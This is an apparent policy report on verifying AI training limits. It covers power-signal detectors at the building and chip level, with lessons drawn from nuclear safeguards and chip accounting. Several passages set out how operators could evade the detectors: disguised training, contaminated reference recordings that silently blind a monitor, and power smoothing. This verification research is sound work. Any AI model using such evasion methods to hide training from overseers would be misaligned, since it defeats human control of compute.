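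A training run's power draw rises while the chips compute and falls while they communicate. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new kind of power supply for AI servers, reports that an H100's power draw falls by about 80% within milliseconds. For a whole data center, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* uses a drop of about 30%, based on published measurements, and a cycle of roughly two-thirds of a second to two seconds. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) reports that some runs also fluctuate faster, 5 to 30 times a second, within the high-power phase.

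Engineers at Meta observed these large swings in a 150-megawatt cluster of 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the swings add up across the whole site when one pre-training run uses most of the chips.

Serving users looks different because requests arrive at random times and vary in length. The software adds and removes requests at every step, so the work never settles into a fixed cycle. Servers working for different users also don't wait for each other, so most of their power fluctuations cancel out. The combined swing of 100 such servers is typically only ten times that of one server, compared with 100 times if they worked in step.

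An electricity bill shows none of this because it gives only one total for a month, which contains about 2.6 million one-second cycles. Even a quarter-hourly smart meter reading averages over about 900 cycles.

### Finding the rhythm at the building's meter

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, describes a detector for a whole data center. They had no power recordings from a real site, so they used simulated ones. In the simulated training site, one large training run accounted for 90% of the AI workload's peak power, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. In the comparison site, inference replaced the large run.

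The rhythm of a real run drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so a search for one fixed frequency can lose it. The detector instead divides a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second frames. In each frame it measures how far every frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second stands out from the others. It then looks for the best path from frame to frame:

**score = average prominence along the path − penalty for changes in frequency**

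A training run scores high because its rhythm is strong and changes slowly. Inference also produces peaks, but they are scattered, so a path connecting them has to keep jumping. Sonar operators and physicists searching for gravitational waves use the same method to follow faint, drifting signals.

With the threshold set so that 1% of the comparison recordings caused a false alarm, the detector found every training run whose rhythm was steady or drifted moderately, and 96% of those whose rhythm drifted most. The better of two simpler tests, which looked for a fixed frequency, found 98% of the steady runs but only 23% of the moderately drifting ones.

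The meter has to take at least two readings a second, and each reading can average over no more than half a second. When Kimpson, Baker and Graham lengthened the averaging to one second, detection fell to 32%. An average over one full cycle is the same wherever in the cycle it starts, so the rhythm disappears. Suitable meters are not unusual, but a verifier can't assume that an operator's existing records are detailed enough. The rack sensors in Meta's cluster average over one second, and the system logs their readings only every few seconds.

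### Recognising training on a single chip

A probe on one chip can record far more detail than a building's meter. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200, a successor to the H100, and made 930 five-second recordings. The recordings covered inference and three forms of training on 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, as well as 25 kinds of non-AI activity. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not among its examples, compared with 55% for always guessing "training".

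The update is the most recognisable part of training. During it, the chip mostly moves data in and out of memory, so its power dips briefly. The probe took about 10 million samples a second, but the classifier was still 95% accurate when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one in 256, or around 38,000 a second. That is still thousands of times faster than the building's meter needs to sample.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the chips' built-in counters instead of a probe. The counters report memory use, temperature and clock speed as well as power, which probably explains why one reading a second was enough. Over 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop chip to servers with eight data center GPUs, their classifier reached 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the recordings without training. These figures assume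 accurate readings, but the operator controls the counters, so the method would need tamper-resistant hardware. An external probe avoids that problem, but inspectors would have to install it on the operator's servers and protect it.

Kimpson used a different method, which needs no examples of training. Using one H200 and a small model of 168 million parameters, he recorded the current only during work that an operator might declare: generating text, reading prompts and idling. A monitor raised an alarm whenever the current differed from those recordings for a few seconds. On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 complete episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among declared inference. The monitor caught all of them, though in 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began. For the rest, the median delay was 3.0 seconds.

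The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time and generated text for less than half an hour. The monitor raised no false alarms while the chip was generating text, but that test was too short to rule out a rate of six an hour.

### How detection changed when operators disguised training

All four studies also tested disguised training. The table gives each study's main result, then its result against the most effective disguise it tested.

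| Study | Main result | Most effective disguise | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | 96 to 100% of five-minute recordings detected | 27% of recordings detected, but 87% of runs within a day | 93% more computation for the same result |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% of recordings sorted correctly | 48 to 88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule | 28 to 69% of training speed, across all disguises |
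| Rahman and Tajdari | 98% of recordings sorted correctly | 43% detected | No figure |
| Kimpson | 188 of 188 hidden episodes detected | At least 99.9% of recordings detected | No figure |

Most disguises failed to hide training from the detector, which still found at least 95% of runs in 43 of the 46 settings that Kimpson, Baker and Graham tried in the simulated data center. The most effective disguise didn't slow the chips down, but the model learned less from each operation, and making up for that took 93% more computation, or 81% after some tuning. The 93% figure comes from a model with only 30 million parameters, so it may not apply to a leading one. If it did, the 10²⁶ FLOP run in the H100 example would use about 190 gigawatt-hours of electricity instead of 98.

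A disguise also has to work for the whole run, which may last months. If a detector had an independent 43% chance of catching training in each recording, its chance of missing it in all of ten recordings would be only about 0.4%. But recordings of the same run are not independent, because a disguise that works in one is likely to work in the next. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated this by following 200 disguised runs for a day each and combining the evidence across recordings. Their test missed 13% of the runs, and longer observation would not have helped with nearly all of these. Without combining the evidence, testing every five minutes with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce nearly three false alarms a day at an honest site. The combined test falsely flagged only about one honest site in a thousand per day.

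Using disguises the classifier had not seen helped the operator most. Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds of inventing new disguises and then retraining the classifier on them. The classifier detected every disguise it had been trained on and averaged 92% on unfamiliar ones. The 43% figure comes from a disguise they designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. A government hiding a training run could similarly test disguises on its own chips until one worked, and the verifier would not see that disguise in advance.

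Kimpson's near-perfect result is partly due to an easier test. The disguises did not adapt to the monitor, and they did not include the disguise that had reduced detection most in the two earlier single-chip studies.

### When a reference recording fails silently

Kimpson's monitor depends entirely on its reference recordings of declared work. The verifier uses some of these recordings to train the monitor to recognize declared work, and others to set the alarm threshold. Errors in either set can ruin the monitor, and some are much easier to notice than others.

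Inspectors might forget to record the chip while it is idle. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference entirely, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle time. This error would make the monitor useless, but the inspectors would quickly realise that something was wrong.

The outcome was worse when Kimpson left idling out of the first set of recordings but kept it in the second. The monitor had not learned what idling looked like, so it treated idling as very unusual, and the threshold rose until neither idling nor hidden training caused alarms. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so it would have seemed to be working perfectly to anyone who didn't know about the hidden training.

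An operator could cause the same failure deliberately by training while inspectors make the reference recordings. In Kimpson's tests, a small amount of training in those recordings was enough to hide the disguised run that most resembled declared work, and the monitor again gave no warning. Inspectors therefore have to control what the chip does during the recordings, and they can't accept recordings from the operator.

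Verifiers can also test the monitor by running known training on the chip. A working monitor flagged all of it, whereas the one with the raised threshold flagged 0.17%. But a monitor can pass this test and still miss hidden training. When the reference included a small amount of training, the monitor caught more than 99% of ordinary training but missed the disguised run. The test has to resemble the training an operator might hide, and the verifier may not know what that looks like.

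References also go out of date. In a smaller experiment, Kimpson made references from about four minutes of a text-generation run on one day. They flagged 11% of the rest of that run and 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Recording over several days largely fixed this, but a commercial site that serves many models and keeps changing its software would need new recordings often. Kimpson did not test how quickly the amount of recording would grow.

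### What an alarm means

An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means that the chip did something its operator had not declared, which may not be training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran non-AI programs. It also flagged every recording of a run that discarded its updates and so left the model unchanged. Its scores for hidden training, ordinary training and non-AI work all fell in the same narrow range, so a higher score was not stronger evidence of training.

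An alarm might have an innocent explanation, such as a repair or a mistake in the declaration. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not by itself prove a violation.

Detectors that look specifically for training have a similar problem, because other work can draw power in the same rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated five loads that trained nothing, including user requests arriving at regular intervals and the cycling of a chip's own power controls. Three detection methods each flagged at least 97% of the recordings of each load. A faster meter could not distinguish two loads that draw power in exactly the same pattern.

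Some ordinary inference may cause such alarms too. A company that tests a model on a large set of questions overnight can keep many chips repeating similar steps, with no user requests to break up the pattern. If the agreement allows small training runs, their rhythms will also trigger the detector. The verifier would then have to work out the size of each run, which the power reading bounds only loosely.

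### From one chip to a working data center

Nobody has tested any of these methods on a real AI data center. The simulated training load is based on published measurements, but the model's original developers could not check it numerically against a real site because operators keep such data to themselves. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* also notes the lack of real-world data. The simulated inference load has less evidence behind it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham built it from what is known about serving software and chose the size of its fluctuations themselves, and the false-alarm rate depends on that size.

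The single-chip studies also tested a narrow range of inference. Gargiulo and Kulp's models processed prompts but never generated text, and Rahman and Tajdari did not test servers with many simultaneous users, so it is hard to know how their classifiers would perform on a busy commercial service. Kimpson tried two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One caught all three hidden runs it was given but labelled every recording of prompt processing as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but completely missed the hardest hidden run. A verifier could not have predicted from the classifiers themselves which error to expect.

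Larger scale should make training easier to detect in some ways. The training rhythm in a single A100's power draw is weak, about 0.4% of its power in Kimpson, Baker and Graham's measurements, because the chip has no others to wait for. Rahman and Tajdari also found disguised training easier to catch when it used several chips, and detected at least 99.6% of it on servers with up to eight. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, and an operator would have to disguise the communication between them as well as their computing.

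But more monitors mean more false alarms. One false alarm per 8.8 hours is tolerable for one chip, but at the 100-megawatt example site, with 71,400 chips, that rate would produce about 8,000 an hour. The verifier could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when alarms came from many chips at once, as they should during a large training run. That seems workable, though none of the four studies tried it.

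### Equipment that smooths power swings

Operators already have good reasons to smooth out the rapid power swings that the building-level detector needs. Malik (2026), in *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers*, reports that these swings are wearing out batteries, generators and cooling systems much sooner than expected. 董, in *AI数据中心用电新难题*, reports that after gas turbines cracked at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the operator installed batteries to smooth the load. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation has also issued a rare Level 3 alert telling large data centers to deal with the risk they pose to the grid.

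One solution is to put batteries between the chips and the grid. *EasyRider* proposes building them into each rack, so that the grid supplies a gradually changing load. A meter at the building's grid connection would then record little or no rhythm. The verifier could instead measure the power between the batteries and the chips, or the power flowing in and out of the batteries, which follows the same rhythm. But if the batteries are inside the racks, the meters must be too, and operators may refuse to have them there.

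Software smoothing is harder to get around because it changes how much power the chips themselves draw. Ardestani and colleagues report that smoothing software completely removed the training pulses from their cluster's power and slowed the work by less than 3%. That is a much smaller burden than the 93% extra computation required by the best disguise in the simulated data center, and the operator would have a legitimate reason to use smoothing software.

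A sensitive detector might still have found the rhythm. Meta's engineers wanted to protect the power supply, and a swing too small to damage anything might be large enough to detect. In Kimpson, Baker and Graham's simulations, detection fell by at most two percentage points when the site's power equipment suppressed half of the swing around the training frequency. When it suppressed 90% or more, detection fell as low as 45%. They did not simulate equipment that removes the swing entirely.

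An agreement could require operators to report their smoothing equipment and switch it off during short tests. But switching it off at full load could damage the site, and operators would know when the tests were happening. Smoothing is likely to become standard at large sites, so a verifier should not count on a clear rhythm in the building's meter readings.

### Reinforcement learning

The four studies treat training and inference as separate activities, but reinforcement learning combines them. In this form of training, the model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the chips update the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The attempts are inference, and they can take up most of the computing time. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to improve models' reasoning and ability to act as agents.

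None of the four studies tested reinforcement learning. Kimpson counted a five-second recording as training only if it included a complete update. By that standard, several minutes of a model attempting tasks would count as inference, even though the attempts are part of a training run. A run that alternated between long periods of attempts and short updates would produce a slow cycle in power use, but the building-level detector ignores cycles longer than about three seconds.

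Developers can also run the attempts and the updates on separate chips. A classifier that labelled the chips running the attempts "inference" would be correct, since they do the same work as chips that serve customers. The difference is where their answers go, which a power reading doesn't show. The verifier would need network records or access to the operator's software to find out.

The agreement would have to specify whether the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning count towards a training limit. If they do, the verifier has to distinguish them from the work of serving customers. Otherwise, an operator could do most of the computation for a run without using up its allowance.

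## Electricity clues and material accounting in nuclear verification

For decades, governments have used electricity data and bookkeeping to help them look for hidden nuclear plants and check declared ones. Intelligence analysts have used a secret plant's electricity supply to estimate how much bomb material it makes. At declared plants, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, compares the operator's books with the nuclear material in the building.

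### A power grid in a magazine photograph

In August 1958, Charles Reeves was studying the power supply of Soviet nuclear sites for the CIA. He had once controlled the flow of electricity around Boston. A Soviet magazine had just printed a photograph of the control room for the electricity grid in the Urals, where some of the most important nuclear sites were located. A diagram of the grid covered the wall behind the operators, but censors had taped over the names and meters. In *The Decryption of a Picture*, Reeves's colleague Lowenhaupt (1967) describes how Reeves read the diagram despite the censorship.

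Reeves first identified an unusually long board on the wall, whose connections matched a trade journal's diagram of a hydroelectric station with 24 small generators. He then followed the lines to neighbouring stations and compared the number of generator symbols on each board with other evidence, such as the five and eight generators that British engineers had seen at two stations in 1957. He also used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war, and photographs taken from balloons. A Soviet book gave the length of a new line "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railway from the line's northern end and arrived at Verkh Neyvinsk, where the Soviet Union enriched uranium.

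Once Reeves knew which generators and lines could serve each site, he could calculate the flow of power. In April 1959 he put the supply to the enrichment plant at 1,000 megawatts, give or take 15%. A U-2 spy plane photographed the plant that July, and the pictures showed that his estimate was about 10% too high.

That is at least as accurate as today's estimates of data center power from cooling equipment, but it took one expert eight months, and the CIA already knew where the enrichment plant was. The power supply also did not reveal what a site was for. Reeves estimated that up to 100 megawatts went to an unidentified complex further north, and only the U-2 photographs showed that it made and stored nuclear weapons. Interpreting a photograph could also take months, which Lowenhaupt says in *Mission to Birch Woods* would have shocked him at the time. He had expected the photographs to reveal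 the plants' use of electricity and cooling water.

### How centrifuges removed the clue

Reeves's figure was useful because an enrichment plant's output is proportional to its electricity use, as long as the process stays the same. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a weapon needs a much higher share. Engineers measure the effort of raising that share in separative work units (SWU). It takes roughly 5,000 SWU to turn natural uranium into enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb.

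The Soviet plant used gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. Diffusion takes 2,400 to 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU according to Italy's energy research agency, ENEA (2007), and up to 3,000 according to World Nuclear University (2025). At those rates, 1,000 megawatts would produce about 2.9 to 3.7 million SWU a year, enough for 580 to 730 bombs. The Soviet plants of the 1950s may have been less efficient, which would lower the SWU and bomb estimates.

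Gas centrifuges separate uranium by spinning it very fast. ENEA gives their electricity use as 50 to 60 kilowatt-hours, a reduction of 40 to 60 times. The table shows the average power each process would need. Its last row is the capacity of France's Georges Besse II centrifuge plant, which replaced a diffusion plant on the same site, as described in the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*.

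| Output in a year | Separative work | Power with diffusion | Power with centrifuges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium for one bomb | 5,000 SWU | 1.4 to 1.7 MW | 29 to 34 kW |
| Uranium for 20 bombs | 100,000 SWU | 27 to 34 MW | 0.6 to 0.7 MW |
| Fuel from a large commercial plant | 7.5 million SWU | 2,050 to 2,570 MW | 43 to 51 MW |

A centrifuge plant that makes material for one bomb a year needs about as much power as 20 to 25 H100s. It would be practically impossible to find among ordinary electricity customers.

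The United States had early warning of this change. The modern centrifuge came from the Soviet Union, where Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war, worked on it. According to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, US intelligence agents intercepted Zippe after his release in 1956, and he later repeated his work at the University of Virginia. In the 1960s the Soviet Union began installing centrifuges at the same Urals site that Reeves had studied. An analyst who applied the diffusion figure to a centrifuge plant would have underestimated its output by a factor of 40 to 60, even with an exact measurement of its power use.

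Later secret plants used centrifuges from the start. Iran built its Fordow plant inside a mountain for about 3,000 of them and disclosed it only in September 2009. If each machine did roughly one SWU a year and used electricity at ENEA's rate, enrichment at Fordow would have drawn about 19 kilowatts. Even at five times that rate, it would have drawn less than 100 kilowatts, and a search of electricity records for so small a load would produce almost nothing but false alarms. American officials said they had known about Fordow for years, but they had other kinds of intelligence.

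AI hardware has not yet had a change this large. Going from H100s with 16-bit numbers to Rubin chips with 8-bit numbers cuts the energy needed for a given amount of computation by a factor of five to ten. But the nuclear case shows that a verifier who relies on electricity has to keep track of changes in the technology inside the building.

### Iraq's calutrons

Heavy electricity use does not guarantee that an enrichment program will be discovered, either. In the 1980s Iraq enriched uranium with calutrons, which use large electromagnets to separate uranium isotopes. The United States had given them up decades earlier because they used so much electricity. Iraq chose them because they were relatively simple and it could buy the magnet material without running into technology export restrictions.

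IAEA inspectors visited Iraq regularly during those years but missed the programme, because they went to the nuclear sites Iraq had declared and the calutrons were elsewhere. They uncovered it only in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to let them inspect other sites. That June they photographed calutron parts on trucks.

Iraq had taken steps to disguise its sites, but the inspectors also had no authority to follow up on a suspicious power supply. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. Countries that accept it report much more about their nuclear work and let inspectors visit other locations, normally with at least 24 hours' notice. This gave inspectors a way to act on clues such as an odd electricity bill. However, the IAEA's own head of safeguards conceded that the new powers could not ensure the discovery of every undeclared activity (Lyman, 2005, *Can Nuclear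 Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*).

### The material balance

At a declared plant, inspectors start from the operator's books. The operator records how much nuclear material was there at the last stocktaking, how much has arrived and how much has left, and then measures what remains. The IAEA, in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), calls the difference between the books and the measured stock material unaccounted for, or MUF:

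**MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

Suppose a plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium. It receives 7,480 kilograms in used fuel and ships 7,420 as product and waste, and its year-end inventory measures 520. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is 500 + 7,480 − 7,420 − 520, or 40 kilograms.

Inspectors judge whether 40 kilograms is a lot by using a unit called the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. These amounts allow for manufacturing losses, so they are larger than a finished bomb would need. The missing 40 kilograms would be five significant quantities.

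Inspectors also have deadlines, based on how long a country would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 weeks for pure plutonium compounds, 1 to 3 months for plutonium still inside used fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. For separated plutonium, inspectors therefore aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month if someone takes it all at once, or within a year if they take it gradually.

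### What a 1% error hides at a large plant

The 40 kilograms may not be missing. The plant chops up solid rods of used fuel and dissolves them in acid, and some plutonium sticks to pipes, filters and scraps of metal along the way. Every measurement also has some error. For a plant like this, the IAEA expects that error to have a standard deviation of about 1% of the plutonium that passes through, or 75 kilograms in this example. An honest operator would therefore report a gap of 40 kilograms or more in about three years out of ten by chance alone.

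The inspectors have to set an alarm level high enough to spare honest operators. To limit false alarms to 5%, they need a level of 1.645 standard deviations, or 123 kilograms. But a thief who took exactly 123 kilograms would set off the alarm only half the time, because errors go both ways. For a 95% chance of detection the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger:

**smallest loss reliably detected = 3.29 × measurement error × material handled**

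That comes to 246 kilograms, or more than 30 bombs' worth. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated it in 1990 for Japan's Rokkasho plant, which was designed to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, and Lyman repeated the figure in 2005 because the expected error had not improved. If inspectors accepted only 1% false alarms, the figure would rise to about 297 kilograms. The method is practically useless for detecting the loss of a single bomb's worth, because taking 8 kilograms raises the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%.

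More frequent stocktaking helps, since less plutonium passes through between measurements. With a weekly balance, the formula gives 4.7 kilograms, which is less than one significant quantity. But a full stocktaking of a large plant takes about a week, so doing one every week would leave no time to run the plant. Operators can instead estimate the plutonium inside equipment while it is running, but the errors are larger.

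Weekly balances also do less to reveal slow theft. If the weekly errors were random, many would cancel over a year, and inspectors could reliably detect a total loss of about 34 kilograms. But a badly calibrated instrument makes the same error every week, so the errors add up. In the worst case, the smallest yearly loss inspectors could reliably detect is again 246 kilograms.

The size of the plant matters as much as the quality of the instruments. This table shows the most plutonium that each kind of facility could handle between stocktakings before a loss of 8 kilograms became too small to detect reliably. The limits come from the formula above and the IAEA's expected errors for each kind of facility.

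| Facility | Expected error | Most plutonium between stocktakings |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 486 kg |
| Reprocessing of used fuel | 1% | 243 kg |
| Scrap storage | 4% | 61 kg |
| Waste storage | 25% | 10 kg |

A small reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe in Germany, which produced around 300 kilograms of plutonium a year until 1990, was only slightly too large for annual stocktaking, while the Rokkasho plant is about thirty times too large. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) calls Rokkasho the largest challenge the IAEA had faced.

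Besides accounting for material, inspectors use cameras and seals to check that nobody opens a tank or moves material without permission. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, consider these useful but no substitute for accounting, because a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps to watch. They are critics of the industry, but the 246-kilogram figure follows from the IAEA's own estimate of measurement error.

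### The missing plutonium at Tokai

Japan's first reprocessing plant opened at Tokai in 1977. In January 2003 the Japanese government disclosed that, since opening, the plant had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium than power companies had calculated they were sending, a gap of about 26 significant quantities. This is a shipper/receiver difference rather than a MUF, because it compares two parties' figures for the same fuel, but it raises the same question. By 2003 the plant had processed 1,003 tonnes of fuel and extracted 6.9 tonnes of plutonium, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003).

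Two months later the government had explained most of it. A 2003 report by the science ministry (MEXT), *核燃料サイクル開発機構東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況*, attributes 106 kilograms to plutonium that had gone into liquid waste without passing through the tank where the plant measured its receipts. Another 29 kilograms had decayed before the fuel was processed, and 12 kilograms had stuck to the metal tubes that held the fuel. That left 59 kilograms, or 0.9% of all the plutonium processed, which the ministry considered a reasonable measurement error.

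The IAEA agreed and said it remained confident that nobody had diverted any material. That is probably right, since inspectors and cameras had been at the plant throughout. But 59 kilograms is enough for seven bombs, and Lyman doubts that anyone could know the other amounts as precisely as the ministry reported them. The explanation came 25 years after the plant opened. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the IAEA and Japan did not agree on sampling the liquid waste until 1996. The ministry admitted the correction had taken too long.

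A fuel factory at the same complex had a similar problem. Between 1988 and 1994, about 69 kilograms of plutonium became unaccounted for, probably because it was stuck inside the equipment as powder. The operator could measure the powder in place only to within about 15%, or 10 kilograms, so even if all of it was there, the IAEA could not rule out the loss of enough plutonium for one bomb. The operator resisted taking the equipment apart until the discrepancy became public. Cleaning and replacing the equipment then took more than two years and cost $100 million, and the discrepancy fell below 10 kilograms.

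In 2005, nuclear accounting staff at Britain's THORP reprocessing plant noticed that less material was reaching a measuring tank than they expected from their records. A broken pipe had been leaking into a sealed concrete cell for about eight months. World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence* gives the regulator's estimate of the leak as 83,000 litres of liquid containing about 160 kilograms of plutonium. Nobody had stolen it, and workers pumped it back. The case still counts in favor of accounting, because staff used it to find a leak that several safety instruments had not revealed. But the operator had claimed to track its material in near real time, and it still took months to notice a leak containing enough plutonium for some twenty bombs.

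### From a discrepancy to an accusation

The IAEA calls an inconsistency between records, or between the records and what inspectors see, a discrepancy. Inspectors first look for an innocent cause, such as a copying mistake or a faulty scale. If the gap in the stock is too large for measurement error to explain, they classify it as a possible anomaly, an unusual finding that might result from diversion. If the country can't resolve it, the IAEA may be unable to conclude that all the material is in peaceful use. Its governing board can then find the country in breach of its obligations and report it to the UN Security Council.

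Missing material counts as an anomaly, and so does refusing access to inspectors, changing a plant's design without reporting it, or tampering with a camera. An AI agreement could usefully copy this rule. If a data center operator blocked an inspection or cut the cable to a power meter, the verifier would not have to prove that the operator had been training a model in the meantime.

The procedure still forces inspectors to choose between raising the alarm early, when they will often be wrong, and waiting for certainty and missing the deadline, as Kuperman and colleagues point out. Frequent false alarms can also lead operators to ignore the warnings or switch the equipment off. Lyman argues that the public now accepts false alarms at airports and would accept more of them at plutonium plants. The comparison is weak, because airport staff can clear a false alarm in a few minutes by opening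 a bag, whereas clearing the one at the Tokai fuel factory took years. It would fit AI verification better if verifiers could settle an alarm by re-running a piece of declared work.

All of this depends on access that operators are reluctant to give. In 2004 Brazil hid much of an enrichment plant from IAEA inspectors behind walls and coverings to protect commercial secrets, and the two sides took months to agree on a visit. Inspectors have also found that they need to be involved before a plant is built. In the early years, operators did not have to describe a new plant to the IAEA until six months before opening it, which was too late to design the measuring equipment into the building. Companies are now building very large data centers without consulting any verifier, so inspectors may face the same difficulty with power meters.

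### Counting items and measuring bulk

Inspectors can account for the material at many nuclear facilities by counting it instead of measuring it. A power reactor receives fuel in sealed assemblies with serial numbers and later removes the same assemblies. The IAEA classes most reactors and fuel stores as item facilities, where inspectors count the items, check their identities and confirm that nobody has opened them. Material unaccounted for (MUF) at such a facility should be exactly zero, and any other figure means a mistake or something more serious, such as diversion. Reprocessing and enrichment plants are bulk facilities, which handle liquids, gases and powders that have to be measured, so their MUF is rarely zero.

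The difference in sensitivity is large. Suppose a store holds 1,000 sealed drums with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each. To get 8 kilograms, a thief has to empty at least four drums. The IAEA's sampling formula gives the number that an inspector must open:

**drums to check = drums in store × (1 − accepted chance of missing the theft^(1 ÷ drums emptied))**

The inspector has to check 438 drums for a 90% chance of finding at least one empty one, or 160 for a 50% chance. If the same 2,000 kilograms were in a liquid measured to within 1%, the smallest loss the inspector could reliably detect would be 66 kilograms. Counting works this well only while the seals hold. If a thief could take a little from every drum, the inspector would have to measure the contents, as at a bulk facility.

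AI chips resemble nuclear material that is counted as individual items. They have serial numbers, and a server can be sealed like a drum of nuclear material. A verifier can therefore compare the number of chips on record with the number found, and the difference should be zero once broken and scrapped chips are included.

Electricity and computation resemble bulk material because they flow continuously and a verifier can only measure them. Electricity can be measured more accurately than plutonium. If a site draws 100 megawatts and the meter's 0.5% error is treated as a standard deviation, the formula for the smallest reliably detectable loss gives 1.6 megawatts. Over 90 days, that would be enough power for a training run of about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

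Computation is far harder to measure than nuclear material because the verifier has to infer it from electricity use. In the A100 experiments, the energy used per declared 16-bit operation varied by about a third on either side of the middle value. That is closer to the 25% error that the IAEA expects for stored waste than to the 1% it expects for reprocessing. As with plutonium, the same percentage error can hide more computation at a larger site, so declared data centers become harder to account for as they grow. Hidden data centers are harder to find when they are smaller.

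### Where the comparison fails

Plutonium persists, so technicians at Tokai could sample waste tanks that had been filling for years and find 106 kilograms of it that the plant had never recorded. When a training run ends, its electricity has turned into heat and the chips are the same as before, so there is no closing stock to enter in the MUF equation.

Uranium enrichment, like AI training, is a kind of work, but it leaves better evidence of how much was done. An enrichment plant produces both enriched and depleted uranium, and an inspector can later calculate how much separative work the plant performed from the quantities and concentrations of both. A training run leaves a model, but the operator can copy the file and take it anywhere. An inspector also can't tell from the file's size how much computation went into it, since a developer can train a model of the same size for a week or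 for months.

An AI verifier therefore has to collect evidence while the computing is happening. Inspectors can measure a plutonium stock again after a camera fails, but if a power meter fails for a week, nobody can later measure the electricity used that week. The verifier then has to rely on the operator's records or re-run the work that the operator says it did.

AI also has no agreed significant quantity. The IAEA applies the same 8-kilogram figure for plutonium everywhere, and that figure rests on the physics of nuclear weapons, which changes little. Proposed prohibitions on AI training range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and the choice determines whether the same monitoring looks adequate or useless. The table shows the computation that a power reading could not exclude over 90 days at the 100-megawatt example site, divided by four possible significant quantities. The best case assumes that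 the verifier re-runs the declared work at a known clock speed and makes the most favorable assumptions about hidden work.

| If one significant quantity is | Not excluded, power reading alone | Not excluded, best case |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 640 | 32 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 64 | 3.2 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 6.4 | 0.32 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 0.64 | 0.03 |

At 10²⁴ FLOP, the best case is about as bad as annual plutonium accounting at Rokkasho, which can miss 30 significant quantities. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the best case would meet a standard that Rokkasho's accounting cannot. The two calculations differ because the AI figures are upper limits for one site over 90 days, while the plutonium figure is for a 95% chance of detection over a year. However, the gap between the rows is much larger than that difference.

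Detection deadlines would also have to be shorter. A country that diverts plutonium must still make it into a weapon, which gives inspectors more time. A finished model is ready to use, so the verifier has to detect a prohibited run before it ends. At 40% utilization, the example site could complete 10²⁵ FLOP in about four days using every chip, or in about 80 days using 5% of them. Detection within one month, the IAEA's goal for plutonium diverted all at once, could come several weeks too late for the four-day run.

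## Counting AI chips from factory to data center

A verifier can count AI chips the way nuclear inspectors count sealed fuel assemblies only if it knows how many chips there should be. The companies that make, assemble and sell the chips each have a partial list, but nobody has a complete one.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

A chip starts as one of dozens of rectangles, called dies, on a silicon wafer. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced dies, using lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands produces, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins dies and memory into a finished chip, and no other company can do this at a comparable scale.

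After packaging, the chips spread out among many more companies. The table follows them to the end of their lives.

| Step | Who does it | What their records can show |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | TSMC for most advanced chips, SMIC for many Chinese ones | Wafers started, dies that work |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory delivered to each customer |
| Packaging | Mostly TSMC | Finished chips |
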